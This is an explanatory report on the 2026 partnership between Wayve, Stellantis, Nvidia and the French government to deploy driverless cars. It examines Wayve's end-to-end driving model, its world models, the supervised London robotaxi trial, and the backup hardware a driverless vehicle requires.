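# The Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia partnership with France on self-driving cars

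## What was announced in Paris on 23 October 2026

On 23 October 2026, the software developer Wayve, the carmaker Stellantis and the chip designer Nvidia announced a collaboration with the French government to put driverless cars on the road in France and speed up their spread across the European Union. Under the plan, Stellantis builds the cars, Nvidia supplies their computer and sensors, and Wayve's software drives them. The partners did not name a city or give a date for a first ride.

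The occasion was the Assises du véhicule autonome, a one-day meeting on driverless transport organised by the French transport ministry at the Cité internationale universitaire in Paris. About 250 people from the sector took part, according to OKDiario's *Francia pone fecha a los coches sin conductor* (2026). After the event, Kapela's *Véhicule autonome* (2026) described the aim of French policy as now being to turn eight years of experiments into commercial services, with real deployment in view within two years.

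### The four parties

Wayve is a London company founded in 2017 that has tested its cars on the city's streets since 2018. Its product, the Wayve AI Driver, uses an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Older systems pass the same data through separate stages that engineers program by hand.

Stellantis is the French, Italian and American group that owns Peugeot, Citroën, Fiat, Maserati and Jeep. Nvidia is an American company that sells the processors used to train and run much of the world's AI, as well as computers for cars. The fourth party is the French government, represented by the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot.

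### Who watches the road

Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5, and the grade depends mostly on what the human still has to do. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person behind the wheel must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. At Level 3 the car takes over the watching in some conditions, and the person must be ready to drive again when the system asks. A Level 4 car needs no human driver at all, as long as it stays inside its operating domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system may drive. A car could be a perfectly good Level 4 vehicle in one city centre and have no permission to leave it. (Level 5 would be a car with no such limits.)

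"Level 2++" is an unofficial industry label for hands-free driving in which the person must still watch the road. Stellantis and Wayve already have an agreement for a system of this kind. Turpin, Tosiani and Piovaccari explained in *Stellantis et Wayve veulent lancer une voiture assistée par l'IA en 2028* that the system would take on more of the driving, in town as well as on motorways, while the driver stays ready to take back control. The first launch of this supervised system is due in North America in 2028. The Paris announcement concerns Level 4, so the 2028 date does not apply to driverless cars in France.

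A robotaxi is a car with an automated driving system that carries paying passengers on request, with or without a person in the driver's seat. Uber and Wayve have offered robotaxi rides in London since September 2026, and every car has a safety driver, a trained person who watches the system and takes over when necessary. Before the launch, Ziady (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* that these would be licensed Uber drivers with extra training. Kaity Fischer, a Wayve executive, told Ziady that the supervised period lets the company build a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe enough to run alone, and that Wayve had no strict timeline for removing the drivers. After safety drivers are removed, a remote supervisor usually still follows one or more vehicles from a distance and can intervene.

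A company can call its service a robotaxi service long before the service reaches Level 4 in a way that passengers would notice. French officials also use the term *véhicule de transport automatisé*, or VTA. Tabarot prefers it to "robotaxi", and Kapela used it when reporting that the taxi company G7 and the French firm Milla want 100 VTAs in the town of Clichy by 2030.

### What each party would bring

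Two news agency reports, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Stellantis* and Europa Press' *Wayve se une a Nvidia y Stellantis para impulsar el vehículo autónomo*, give the fullest accounts of the companies' joint text and describe the same division of labour. Stellantis provides its experience in engineering and mass production and its L4-Ready Platforms, which are vehicle bases designed to accept another company's Level 4 driving system. The platforms carry Hyperion, Nvidia's reference design for the computers and sensors of an automated vehicle. Hyperion runs Halos OS, an Nvidia operating system that NVIDIA (2026) presented in March as a safety foundation for Level 4 driving. The Wayve AI Driver runs on top of Halos OS and decides what the car does.

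The companies said that this combination could make France the centre of an industry stretching "from chips to vehicles". The phrase fits the range of products better than their origins, since Nvidia, which designs the chips, is American and Wayve, which develops the software, is British. Stellantis has the strongest ties to France of the three. Anne Laliron, who heads technology research at Stellantis, called France one of the group's main centres for engineering and development.

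For the government's part, Tabarot promised that France would adapt its regulations to speed up the development of autonomous vehicles, while keeping strict requirements on safety and "data sovereignty", meaning European control over the data that the cars collect. The ministry gave one concrete date, the first half of 2027, for a document on how it will approve such vehicles.

The companies describe the French government as a party to the partnership. In the statement carried by Europa Press, the minister, Tabarot, was pleased to see the collaboration, as if welcoming a project from outside. *Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia et Uber s’allient pour déployer des véhicules autonomes* (2026), in the French trade paper Journal de l'Automobile, falls between the two, saying the companies act "with the support of" the government. The difference would matter a good deal if the state had promised money,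 test sites or an order for vehicles, but the announcement includes no such promise. For now, all three descriptions mean much the same thing, which is that the ministry wants the cars and says it will change the rules to allow them.

That promise covers only part of the plan, because the partners want to speed up deployment across the EU, and France cannot do that by changing French rules. Popa (2026), in *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars*, pointed out that the only EU approval route for fully self-driving cars is capped at 1,500 vehicles a year.

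The text commits Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia to develop autonomous driving with local French partners, which it does not name. Those "responsible for transport operations" are to lead the talks with trade unions, city authorities and other transport interests. The stated aim is for workers and communities to benefit from the change as well as passengers. Operators that have not yet been identified will therefore lead the project's most delicate talks, those about drivers' jobs. Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia have made no commitment of their own to drivers or cities beyond assigning these talks to others.

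### Whether Uber is a partner

Reports of the day differ on which companies were in the deal. Journal de l'Automobile counted Uber as a fourth partner alongside Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia. It listed Uber's ride-hailing network among the things the project would combine, and wrote about why "the four partners" had chosen France. Popa repeated this, citing the French paper and, through it, Stellantis.

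The two agencies name three companies and the government but do not mention Uber. OKDiario, which worked from the press releases of the ministry, Wayve and Stellantis, also described an alliance of three. The only names in the address of the Stellantis release that Popa links to are Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia. Journal Auto mentions Uber, but only in its own prose. The one sentence it quotes directly from Stellantis's statement is about making France a European centre for AI-based mobility.

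On this evidence, Uber was not a party to the announcement of 23 October, but it may still have a part in the plan. The French paper's version clearly draws on an earlier agreement. In June, Stellantis (2026) announced a partnership with Wayve and Uber to explore driverless robotaxis worldwide, using the same L4-Ready Platforms and Wayve software, with passengers booking through Uber's network. Journal Auto may have heard at the conference that the French project would build on that agreement, or it may have combined the two stories itself. The companies say only that local partners will handle transport operations, without specifying who will take bookings or run the cars. Uber is the most likely candidate to take bookings, but its role in France has only been reported in the press, and none of the companies has confirmed it.

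### What the partners did not disclose

The announcement left out many details for a project with government backing. OKDiario found no launch date, fleet size, city or commercial terms. ClubAlfa's *Stellantis teams up with Wayve and NVIDIA as France targets autonomous driving* added that the partners had not yet said which vehicles they would use. An L4-Ready Platform is a vehicle base that could support several quite different models. The choice affects earnings per trip, because a large van can carry more passengers than a small city car.

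It is also unclear what, if anything, the parties signed. They called their arrangement a "collaboration", a word with no fixed legal meaning. The nearest precedent is the June agreement with Uber. The companies' release described it as a partnership, but Vimal (2026), in *Stellantis, Wayve and Uber team up to develop global robotaxi services*, reported that it was a non-binding memorandum of understanding, which any of the three could leave without penalty. The October arrangement may be more or less binding than that, and the public wording is consistent with either.

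A robotaxi fare has to pay for the car, its software and computer, and the company that cleans, charges and dispatches it. The partners have not said who would own the vehicles or bear the loss if they sit idle. Anne-Laure Vincke, Stellantis's head of innovation, said at the conference that the move to large fleets must be profitable for the carmaker, the technology supplier and the operator. Stellantis would have had less need to state this condition in public if it had already agreed terms with the other two.

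Other groups on the same stage were more specific than the Wayve partnership, so the early state of the field probably doesn't explain its vagueness. Bolt, Stellantis and the Greater Paris authority named 2028 for tests in up to five municipalities. The regional transport authority, Île-de-France Mobilités, announced a pilot for early 2028 and named the districts where it would run. Those dates may slip, but they give the public something to hold the promoters to, and the Wayve partnership has offered nothing comparable.

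### Who owns part of whom

Stellantis and Nvidia had already invested in Wayve before the Paris announcement. On 25 February 2026 Wayve (2026) announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in a Series D, a late round of private investment in which investors buy newly issued shares. Financial investors led the round, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Uber and three carmakers took part: Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan. Wayve also gave a figure of $1.5 billion, which includes further money from Uber that depends on milestones in the deployment of Wayve-driven robotaxis. According to Shirouzu's *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, Wayve had raised $2.8 billion in all by July.

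Nvidia and Stellantis both own shares in Wayve, which will run its software on Nvidia computers and supply it for Stellantis cars. Both gain if investors believe that Wayve is expanding in Europe, even if no cars are on French roads yet. Such stakes are common in the industry and not improper, but they make the two companies' choice of Wayve weaker evidence of its software's quality than the same choice by a carmaker with no shares in it. Uber's conditional funding creates a more direct incentive, because new robotaxi launches release the money, which gives Wayve a reason to want Uber in France.

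The shareholdings have not stopped the companies from working with others, either. Nvidia plans to launch robotaxis with its own complete driving system on Uber's network in 28 markets by 2028, so it competes with Wayve as well as supplying it. Stellantis already had a robotaxi agreement with Nvidia, Uber and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and another with the Chinese driving-software company Pony.ai. Any of the three could withdraw from the French project and still have a robotaxi business.

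In the announcement, the companies said one reason France suited them was the €109 billion of investment in artificial intelligence that the country had announced in 2025. That figure, from an AI summit in Paris, is unrelated to these stakes and, as ClubAlfa noted, covers the whole AI sector. The announcement does not assign any of it to driverless cars, and the partnership has no published budget.

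### Why France, and where it stood before

The most practical reason for the choice is probably the market. France has one of the largest app-based ride-hailing markets in Europe, and Paris has a great many VTCs, the French legal category for private-hire cars with drivers, including those booked through Uber. People who already order cars through an app are the natural first customers for robotaxis. The size of the market also means that many drivers in France could lose work to robotaxis.

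The partners' other reasons are more political. Fischer said that by working directly with the French government, the companies could help define how this technology is deployed. Nourie Boraie, who handles European policy for Wayve, told the conference that the company wanted to work closely with every level of government in France, so that others could copy elsewhere what it builds there. Wayve hopes to sell in 27 EU countries, and France, one of the largest, is about to rewrite its rules and has invited the company to take part. That influence is very valuable to Wayve, perhaps more so than the fares from any single city. It is fair to ask whether France benefits equally from letting a supplier help shape the rules for its own product, and the minister's insistence on safety and data requirements seems to partly address this concern.

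Five months earlier, in May, American and Chinese robotaxi companies were announcing trials and partnerships in England, Germany and Switzerland but seemed to have no interest in France, according to Journal Auto's *Véhicule autonome* (2026), which covered a round table on a government-commissioned report. That report, by a team led by the entrepreneur Thomas Matagne, had warned that Europe as a whole was falling behind. Britain was moving faster than the EU, which Japan Today's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* attributed to the British government's efforts to speed up regulation.

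A lack of law does not explain the French gap. A strategy paper from the Ministère de l'Écologie traces the French framework to an ordinance and a decree of 2021, which allow fully automated vehicles with no driver on board so long as someone supervises them. Several speakers at the May round table ranked the French rules among the most developed in the world. One of them was Benjamin Beaudet, who runs the autonomous-shuttle company Beti and called the rules demanding. (A firm that has already learned to work under demanding rules has some reason to like them.)

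France has hosted more than 200 experiments with self-driving vehicles since 2018. Caradisiac's *Première mondiale sur l'A10* (2026) describes two automated electric minibuses that have carried passengers on the A10 motorway south of Paris since March and had covered 40,000 kilometres after six months. The minibuses are public transport on a fixed route, the kind of service French planners tended to favour. The speakers in May wanted autonomous vehicles to complement trains and buses, and did not think the robotaxi was the best model. Anne-Marie Idrac, a former transport minister who leads the national strategy on autonomous vehicles, even suggested finding another word for "robotaxi". According to Journal de l'Automobile, the alliance is meant to make France a base for robotaxis across Europe. This is a real departure from the earlier approach, at least in what the government is willing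 to applaud.

The government's position had begun to shift before October. *France tests Tesla self-driving two months after calling it too risky* (Molle, 2026) reports that the government authorised road tests of Tesla's self-driving system on 2 September, two months after calling the same system too risky. On 4 December Tabarot announced that France would support the system in a European vote on 15 December. In Tesla Mag's *La France votera en faveur*, the minister adds that assisted driving is not autonomous driving and that the driver must stay attentive at all times. Tesla's system is supervised, so its approval would not allow driverless cars. There seems to have been no further news on the Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia project by early December, including on its city, vehicle or date.

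## Wayve's driving software and its London service

Stellantis cars and Nvidia computers would not be enough for a driverless service in France unless the Wayve AI Driver could drive without human supervision. London, where Wayve runs a supervised service with Uber, offers the most evidence on whether it can.

### From camera to steering wheel

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's co-founder and chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed with a summary of his product as a huge neural network that turns sensor readings into motion.

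Wayve's own test cars have fairly modest sensors. Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025) describes a demonstration car in Detroit, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with six cameras and one radar unit at the front. The engineering consultant Juergen Dickmann rode in a similar car near Stuttgart at Wayve's invitation. His *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (2025) reports that the car had no lidar, the laser sensor that many competitors use to measure distance. A rack of Nvidia processors under the boot floor ran the network. Kendall says the same model can also use lidar where a carmaker fits it.

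A computer represents a camera image as a grid of numbers. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that an early Wayve model processed tens of millions of these numbers ten times a second. The network condenses them into a much shorter list, called its internal representation. It learns during training which information is useful for driving, without engineers deciding that a particular number stands for a cyclist.

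Wayve researchers Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, gave representations from the company's driving models to a video generator. It produced new scenes in which the car made the same kind of manoeuvre as in the original recording, such as overtaking or slowing down. This suggests that the representations contain at least the road layout and the car's movement through it.

The network uses this representation to produce a planned path, which specifies how fast the car should go and how sharply it should turn over the next moments. Control software turns the path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats when new images arrive. Passengers in the London cars can watch the planned path on a screen.

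The older, staged design has three main parts. Perception software finds and labels the objects around the car, prediction software estimates where they will go, and planning software chooses a path, often using hand-written rules. The system usually also relies on a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights that someone has to make before the car can drive in an area.

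Suppose a van has double-parked on a narrow street and a cyclist ahead of the car is about to ride around it. In the staged design, perception detects the stationary van and the moving bicycle, and the map supplies the lane edges. Prediction might estimate an 80% chance that the cyclist swings out and a 20% chance that the cyclist stops. The planner compares several paths against its rules on passing distance and lane markings, and picks one that slows the car and lets the cyclist go first. If the car passes too close, engineers can use the log to find the stage that failed. For example, perception may have missed the bicycle, or prediction may have wrongly put the cyclist's most likely move as stopping.

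The weakness of the staged design is that each stage receives only what the previous one was built to output. A cyclist often looks over one shoulder before pulling out. If perception reduces the cyclist to a box with a speed and a direction, the planner gets no information about the glance.

In the end-to-end design, a single network processes the images of the van, the bicycle and the turned head. Its training included many recordings of human drivers holding back behind cyclists in similar places, so the path it produces should hold back too. It can use the turned head if that helped it match the human drivers in training, although nobody programmed it to look for one. But if the car passes too close, there may be no log entry showing that the software failed to detect the cyclist. Engineers have to search for other scenes where the car makes the same mistake, change the training data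 and test again.

Dickmann, who worked on staged systems, thinks they were hard to deploy widely because each new region or vehicle required redoing parts of the engineering and the safety case. Wayve licenses its software to many carmakers, so its business depends on avoiding that work. According to Wayve (2026), the AI Driver needs no high-definition maps and runs entirely on the vehicle's computer.

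Waymo (2026), the Google sister company with the largest driverless service in the United States, defends its maps as an extra input that works like a memory. It says they help in poor visibility and let the computer focus on whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. Waymo's system no longer follows a purely staged design, because its engineers have replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that learns end to end but also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which other software can check while the car is moving. That list, more than the use of neural networks, is probably the main difference between Wayve and Waymo today.

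### Why copying good drivers is not enough

Wayve trains its model largely on recordings of people driving. In the basic method, called imitation learning, the model receives a recorded scene and outputs a path. The training software compares that path with what the human driver did, then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the difference. After millions of scenes, the model tends to do what a human driver would have done.

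Wayve's marketing director, Rudi Rankin, told Tech Brew that this suits situations with no simple stop-or-go rule, because the model has learned from millions of examples of how pedestrians behave. The training recordings come from Wayve's own fleets and from dashcams, carmakers and other fleet operators. Kendall puts the total at tens or hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). He cares more about variety than volume, so his team uses software to find unusual events and scenes the model handles badly, and trains on those.

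A well-known weakness of imitation is that the recordings contain few examples of drivers correcting mistakes, because good drivers rarely drift towards a parked car or enter a bend too fast. The model will still make small errors, and each one puts the car in a position slightly unlike those in its training data. Its next decision is then less reliable and can take the car further from that data.

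A driving model that doesn't recover from its errors can make far more bad decisions than one that does, even if both start making errors equally often. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 6,000 on a ten-minute trip. If the model recovers immediately, an error leads to one bad decision. If it never recovers, an error at a random moment spoils the rest of the trip, which is 3,000 decisions on average. No real car would be left to drive badly for that long, but the example shows why developers care about recovery as well as accuracy.

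One remedy is to let the model drive and have a person correct it, since each correction shows the model how to recover from a mistake. Wayve's first demonstration worked partly this way. According to Ingenia, the system learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver. With under 40 hours of recordings from around Cambridge, the model could soon drive round the block and respond correctly to traffic lights. But this method is slow on real roads, and it would be dangerous to practise recovering from near-collisions with real cyclists.

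### Practising in generated video

Simulators let a driving model make mistakes safely. In a conventional simulator, as in a video game, programmers build the streets and write rules for how other road users behave. Wayve has put much of its research into an alternative called a world model, a neural network trained to predict how a scene will develop after the car takes a given action.

Since 2018, Wayve has worked on neural networks that simulate driving. That year, by Kendall's account, it used a tiny network with 100,000 parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) to simulate a blurry strip of road. The company trained a driving system in that simulation and then used the approach on the road. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) applied the method behind language models to driving. Its model converts video, text and the car's actions into a sequence of discrete units called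 tokens, then learns to predict the next token.

GAIA-2, from 2025, has 8.4 billion parameters and can generate matching video for up to five cameras at once. Russell and colleagues trained it on about 25 million clips of two seconds each from Britain, the United States and Germany, or roughly 14,000 hours. A first network compresses the video by a factor of nearly 400, and the world model works on the compressed version, which can be called *x*. During training, the software mixes *x* with random noise *ε* to give

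*x*<sub>τ</sub> = τ*x* + (1 − τ)*ε*

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). The model learns to predict the difference *x* − *ε*, which is the direction from the noise back to the clip. To generate a new scene, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in 50 small steps. Its users can specify the car's speed and steering, the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users, and the model fills in the rest.

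GAIA-2 is useful for recovery practice because it can continue a real recording with different steering. In one experiment, the researchers imposed a sharp right turn into oncoming traffic on a real video. In the generated continuation, the car slowed as it veered across, and an approaching vehicle swerved to avoid it. The researchers also placed other vehicles in a scene and had them brake suddenly or speed through junctions. A driving model could encounter thousands of such situations without endangering anyone.

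It is less clear how closely the generated events match real ones. GAIA-2 learned from ordinary driving, which includes very few near head-on collisions, so its training data is short of the same events it is supposed to supply to the driving model. The swerving vehicle in the experiment looks plausible, but in a real emergency the other driver might freeze. Russell and colleagues used the word "extrapolates" for some of their more extreme scenes, in which the car leaves the road and drives into a field.

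Their measurements cover how realistic the video looks, how smoothly things move and whether vehicles appear where the user put them, but not how well a car drives. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats as an open question how far realistic generated video improves planning, as opposed to just adding training data. Kendall is confident that it helps, and he credits this kind of training with behaviour he has watched on the road, such as a car edging forward at a blind junction until it has a clear view. That behaviour would be very useful in an old French town centre, but a passenger cannot tell from watching it which part of the training produced it.

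### Driving in 500 cities

Wayve's best-known evidence for its approach is a 2025 road trip that took its AI Driver to more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. The company called the driving "zero-shot", a machine-learning term for performing a task in a new setting without further training on data from that setting. Wayve uses it here to mean that it did not fine-tune the software for a city before testing it there. The claim is attractive for France because it suggests that the partners could start in Lyon or Lille without first mapping them for months.

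The definition allows the model's general training to include some local data. According to Wayve's February release, the model had no data from 219 of the cities, less than 10 kilometres of driving from 260, and less than 100 kilometres from "a further 81". The release doesn't make clear whether the 260 include the 219. If the groups are separate, they total 560 cities, which fits the claim of more than 500. If they overlap, Wayve had at least 100 kilometres of data from many of the other cities. Either way, the model was mostly driving in unfamiliar places, since even 100 kilometres is little more than a long afternoon of city driving.

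Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the first 90 cities took 90 days and over 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas. Wayve had never run the AI Driver in 62% of these cities, but it had already done so in the other 34 or so, which qualifies the description of the trip as a test on unseen roads.

Wayve calls all these hours "supervised". When Tech Brew joined the tour in Detroit for a preplanned 20-minute drive, a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The car correctly waited for a cyclist about to cross its path. Later, a construction worker at an intersection directed the car with gestures, and the operator took over to drive it through. Without an operator, the car would have had to interpret the gestures or stop and call for remote help.

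Neither of Wayve's two accounts reports how often operators took over, how serious the situations were or whether the cars crashed. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the cars drove almost perfectly in the 500 cities or often needed help. Dickmann's experience suggests that they can need little help, at least on a good day. He rode through narrow old-town streets, villages and a motorway section on an icy December morning. Several times he got ready to intervene, but the car had already slowed down. But this was a single drive near Wayve's German base, without heavy rain, snow or low sun, and he described the system as supervised Level 2+.

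Even if the cars had driven those first 10,000 hours without a dangerous error, that record would not be enough to show that they were safe without a safety driver. By a standard statistical rule, it would give 95% confidence only that such errors happen less than about once in 3,300 hours. A taxi that works ten hours a day reaches that total in eleven months, so the record would be consistent with about one dangerous error per car per year. A safety driver could usually catch such an error, but a driverless taxi would have no one to catch it.

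Local data still seems to matter. In March 2025, before most of the tour, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve's model approached its British level of performance in the United States after training on 500 more hours of local data. That is an impressively small amount by industry standards, but the model had performed worse in the United States than in Britain until it received the data. The accounts of the tour don't compare its performance in new cities with its performance in London.

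The tour shows that the model can move between countries with much less preparation than a mapped system needs. Kendall gave another example from Tokyo, where Wayve had journalists riding in a new Nissan prototype four months after first driving in the city. This is good evidence for the supervised product that Stellantis wants for private cars. It is much weaker evidence for driverless taxis in France, which would not have a person to deal with gestures, as one did in Detroit.

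### The London robotaxis

Wayve chose London, the city where it had the most experience, for its first commercial service. Uber (2026) describes the technology as specifically trained on London's roads, so this was far from a zero-shot launch. The choice was sensible for safety, and the French partners may need to build up similar local experience before they can run cars with no one in the driver's seat.

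The service opened on 3 September 2026. Passengers who order an ordinary Uber may get a Mustang Mach-E with the AI Driver, and can switch to a conventional car before it arrives. The service covers all of London except the airports, at no extra charge (Wayve, 2026). The cars are Fords, so the service provides no road experience with the Stellantis vehicles planned for France.

The London fleet is very small. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* gives the same authorised figure, and The Star's *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026) reports fewer than 20 vehicles at launch. The Straits Times also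 quotes Uber's head of product, Wendy Lee, giving a number "in the order of dozens to start", which is best read as a plan.

The cars must have a safety driver because of the type of licence the companies chose. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that TfL licensed them as ordinary private-hire vehicles, so the driver is legally responsible for the whole journey, including the parts the software drives. In May, Britain opened a separate permit scheme that allows trials without a driver, but by early September no operator in London had completed even its first stage.

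Popa says the cars therefore have a driver for legal rather than technical reasons. This is only partly convincing, because although the law requires a driver in every car today, the companies chose this route and have not shown that the cars could manage without one. During a demonstration for the news agency AFP two days before the launch, the operator briefly took control at an intersection near Big Ben. Kaity Fischer of Wayve replied that such moments are why the company starts with safety operators. In an earlier Reuters test ride, described in Geo News' *London's first robotaxis 'expected in months'* (2026), the car coped with buses pulling out, cyclists weaving through traffic and pedestrians stepping onto crossings.

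The figure of 140,000 users given for the service counts people who signed up. Customers in London can set a preference in Uber's app that raises their chance of getting a Wayve car, and Uber's launch statement says that over 140,000 people had done so. The number was already above 100,000 in August, when Wayve and Uber were still preparing early trips for a select few. LBC's *Uber and AI firm Wayve launch first self-driving robotaxis in London* also says that these people "opted in".

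The 140,000 people who signed up could hardly all have taken a ride during the twelve-month trial. If 15 cars each made 20 trips a day, which would be a busy day for a taxi, carrying everyone once would take more than 15 months. The sign-ups are evidence of curiosity, which is useful to Uber, but they don't show how the cars drive or how many passengers would come back.

In November, Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reported that the Wayve journeys were still limited and still had a safety driver. The mayor of London wanted a cap on robotaxi numbers. Later that month, LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* still described a "small fleet" with a human driver in each car. Neither report gives the number of completed rides or interventions. When the service opened, Wayve and Uber had no date for going driverless.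 A month before the opening, Caroline Russell, chair of the London Assembly's transport committee, had said she would not yet expect TfL to consent to it.

Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, welcomed the trial for the safety evidence it can generate. He also warned, in the university's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, that technology tested elsewhere "cannot simply be assumed to be ready for London". A system tested in London likewise cannot be assumed to be ready for Paris. French officials would learn a great deal from the trial's intervention records, especially the causes of each takeover, and are well placed to request them while the rules are still being written.

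### Can anyone check the decisions?

Critics of end-to-end driving call it a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the reasoning in between. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's software in Japan by March 2028, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that the system is the "most advanced" but that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His reservation carries some weight because Nissan has invested in Wayve and has reason to praise it.

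Kendall says the objection was reasonable five or ten years ago but is now out of date, because engineers have much better tools for studying neural networks. He also considers it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to have a single line of code that explains each action. The GAIA-2 experiments give his view some support, since they show that researchers can turn a driving model's internal representation back into a recognisable scene. Wayve's LINGO research programme uses language to train and explain driving models. Such tools can help engineers find patterns in the system's behaviour, but after a crash an investigator needs to know why the car made one particular decision, and a model's fluent explanation may not give the true cause.

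Wayve's second reply is more about safety than explanation. Its driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation as it develops and identifies safe paths through it. In Shirouzu's account, the map comes from the same end-to-end engine that drives the car, not from a separate system that checks it.

The difference matters in the case of the cyclist and the van. If the engine fails to register the cyclist in the dark, its safety map may well show a clear path where the cyclist is. A separate checker with its own sensors or software would be more likely to catch the error, because the two systems would be less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. Wayve may have built more independence into the design than Shirouzu's short description conveys. Kendall says the architecture has to be "safe by design", but he does not explain how. A public description of which parts of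 the system check which others would do much to show how independent the checks are.

Wayve's engineers have a serious argument against putting hand-written rules around the network. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, told Shirouzu that such safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. Kendall thinks hybrids often combine the worst of both approaches. In Leonberg, Dickmann saw the car show this kind of caution on a residential street with children on bicycles, where it chose a speed that suited the visibility instead of matching the posted limit.

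Waymo disagrees and told Shirouzu that end-to-end models alone "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". It is a competitor, but it has driverless cars on public roads in about a dozen cities and claims on its website that they have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. But its explicit checks have not prevented some embarrassing failures. LBC reports that California banned Waymo's cars from motorways in November after several incidents, including one in which three of them drove into a construction zone. The company had already recalled 3,900 cars in June over a related software problem. Wayve's car also failed to handle roadworks in Detroit, so they seem to be hard for both designs.

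Khastgir would not call either technology safer. He is not entirely an outsider, since his department has worked with Wayve. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes the framework they developed for testing driving datasets. Still, his caution seems right, because the London trial is too small and its results too private to support a comparison, and the evidence for Wayve's safety map is mostly the company's own description.

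Regulators who cannot follow a model's reasoning can still test its behaviour in very many situations. Wayve built its newest world model, GAIA-3, for this purpose. James (2025) explains in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce. GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, and EVMagz reports that Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data as GAIA-2 so that it could generate dangerous "what-if" versions of a scene.

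This is a promising way to find faults, but it is harder to use for approving a car. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Dickmann expects the hardest questions for end-to-end systems under European type approval to be about explainability. If an authority accepted GAIA-3 results as proof, it would be relying on one opaque Wayve model for evidence about another. It would first need its own way to check that the generated streets behave like real ones.

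## Stellantis's vehicles and Nvidia's computer

The driver of an ordinary car is also its backup system. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort, and if the brakes weaken, they can press the pedal harder. Stellantis has to add hardware to provide this backup before Wayve's software can drive with nobody at the wheel.

### What a car needs when nobody can take over

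A driverless car needs redundancy, meaning backup components that can take over if the main ones fail. In most cars, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and an electric motor only assists the driver. Without a driver, the motor does all the steering, so the car needs a second motor, or a second set of windings and electronics inside the same one. It also needs a second device that can build up brake pressure, and a second computer to control steering and braking.

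The main systems and their backups all run on electricity. If they shared one battery, a single blown fuse could disable them all, so the car needs two separate power supplies.

The car's sensors also have to overlap. Cameras can read signs and signals but do badly in glare. Radar measures distance and speed through fog, but at low resolution. Lidar measures shapes precisely, even in the dark. A car with all three can often keep driving slowly after losing one.

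After a serious fault, this equipment only has to bring a Level 4 car to a safe stop without human help, not complete the trip. Engineers call that stopped state a minimal risk condition. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on the Paris ring road, where the car needs enough working equipment to reach an exit or the roadside.

### When a computer or a brake fails

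In a typical design, the car's two computers exchange regular signals to confirm that they are working. If the main computer fails, its signals stop and the second computer takes over the steering and brakes. If that takes a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres. If the second computer first had to spend ten seconds starting its software, the car would cover 140 metres with nothing steering it, so the backup has to be running already. Once in control, it switches on the hazard lights, slows the car, looks for a place to stop and alerts the remote supervisor, who can talk to the passengers and send help but could hardly have reacted in time to steer.

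A cheaper backup might simply follow the last path that the main computer planned while braking gently. For a speed *v* and a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*v*² / 2*a* = 13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 32 metres

at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. The car would travel those 32 metres blind for nearly five seconds, and the cyclist might move into its path. So the backup computer needs its own connection to at least some of the sensors.

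A brake fault is harder for the driving software to handle, because the car keeps moving but no longer responds as expected. Cars have two hydraulic brake circuits, each commonly serving one front wheel and the opposite rear wheel. If a leak empties one circuit, the other still works, with roughly half the force. An emergency stop from 50 km/h that normally takes 12 metres then takes about 24, though an electric car's motor can help a little. A human driver feels the pedal sink, presses harder and keeps further back from the car ahead. In a driverless car, a sensor has to detect the lost pressure, and the driving software has to allow for the doubled stopping distance, or it will keep leaving gaps that are too short.

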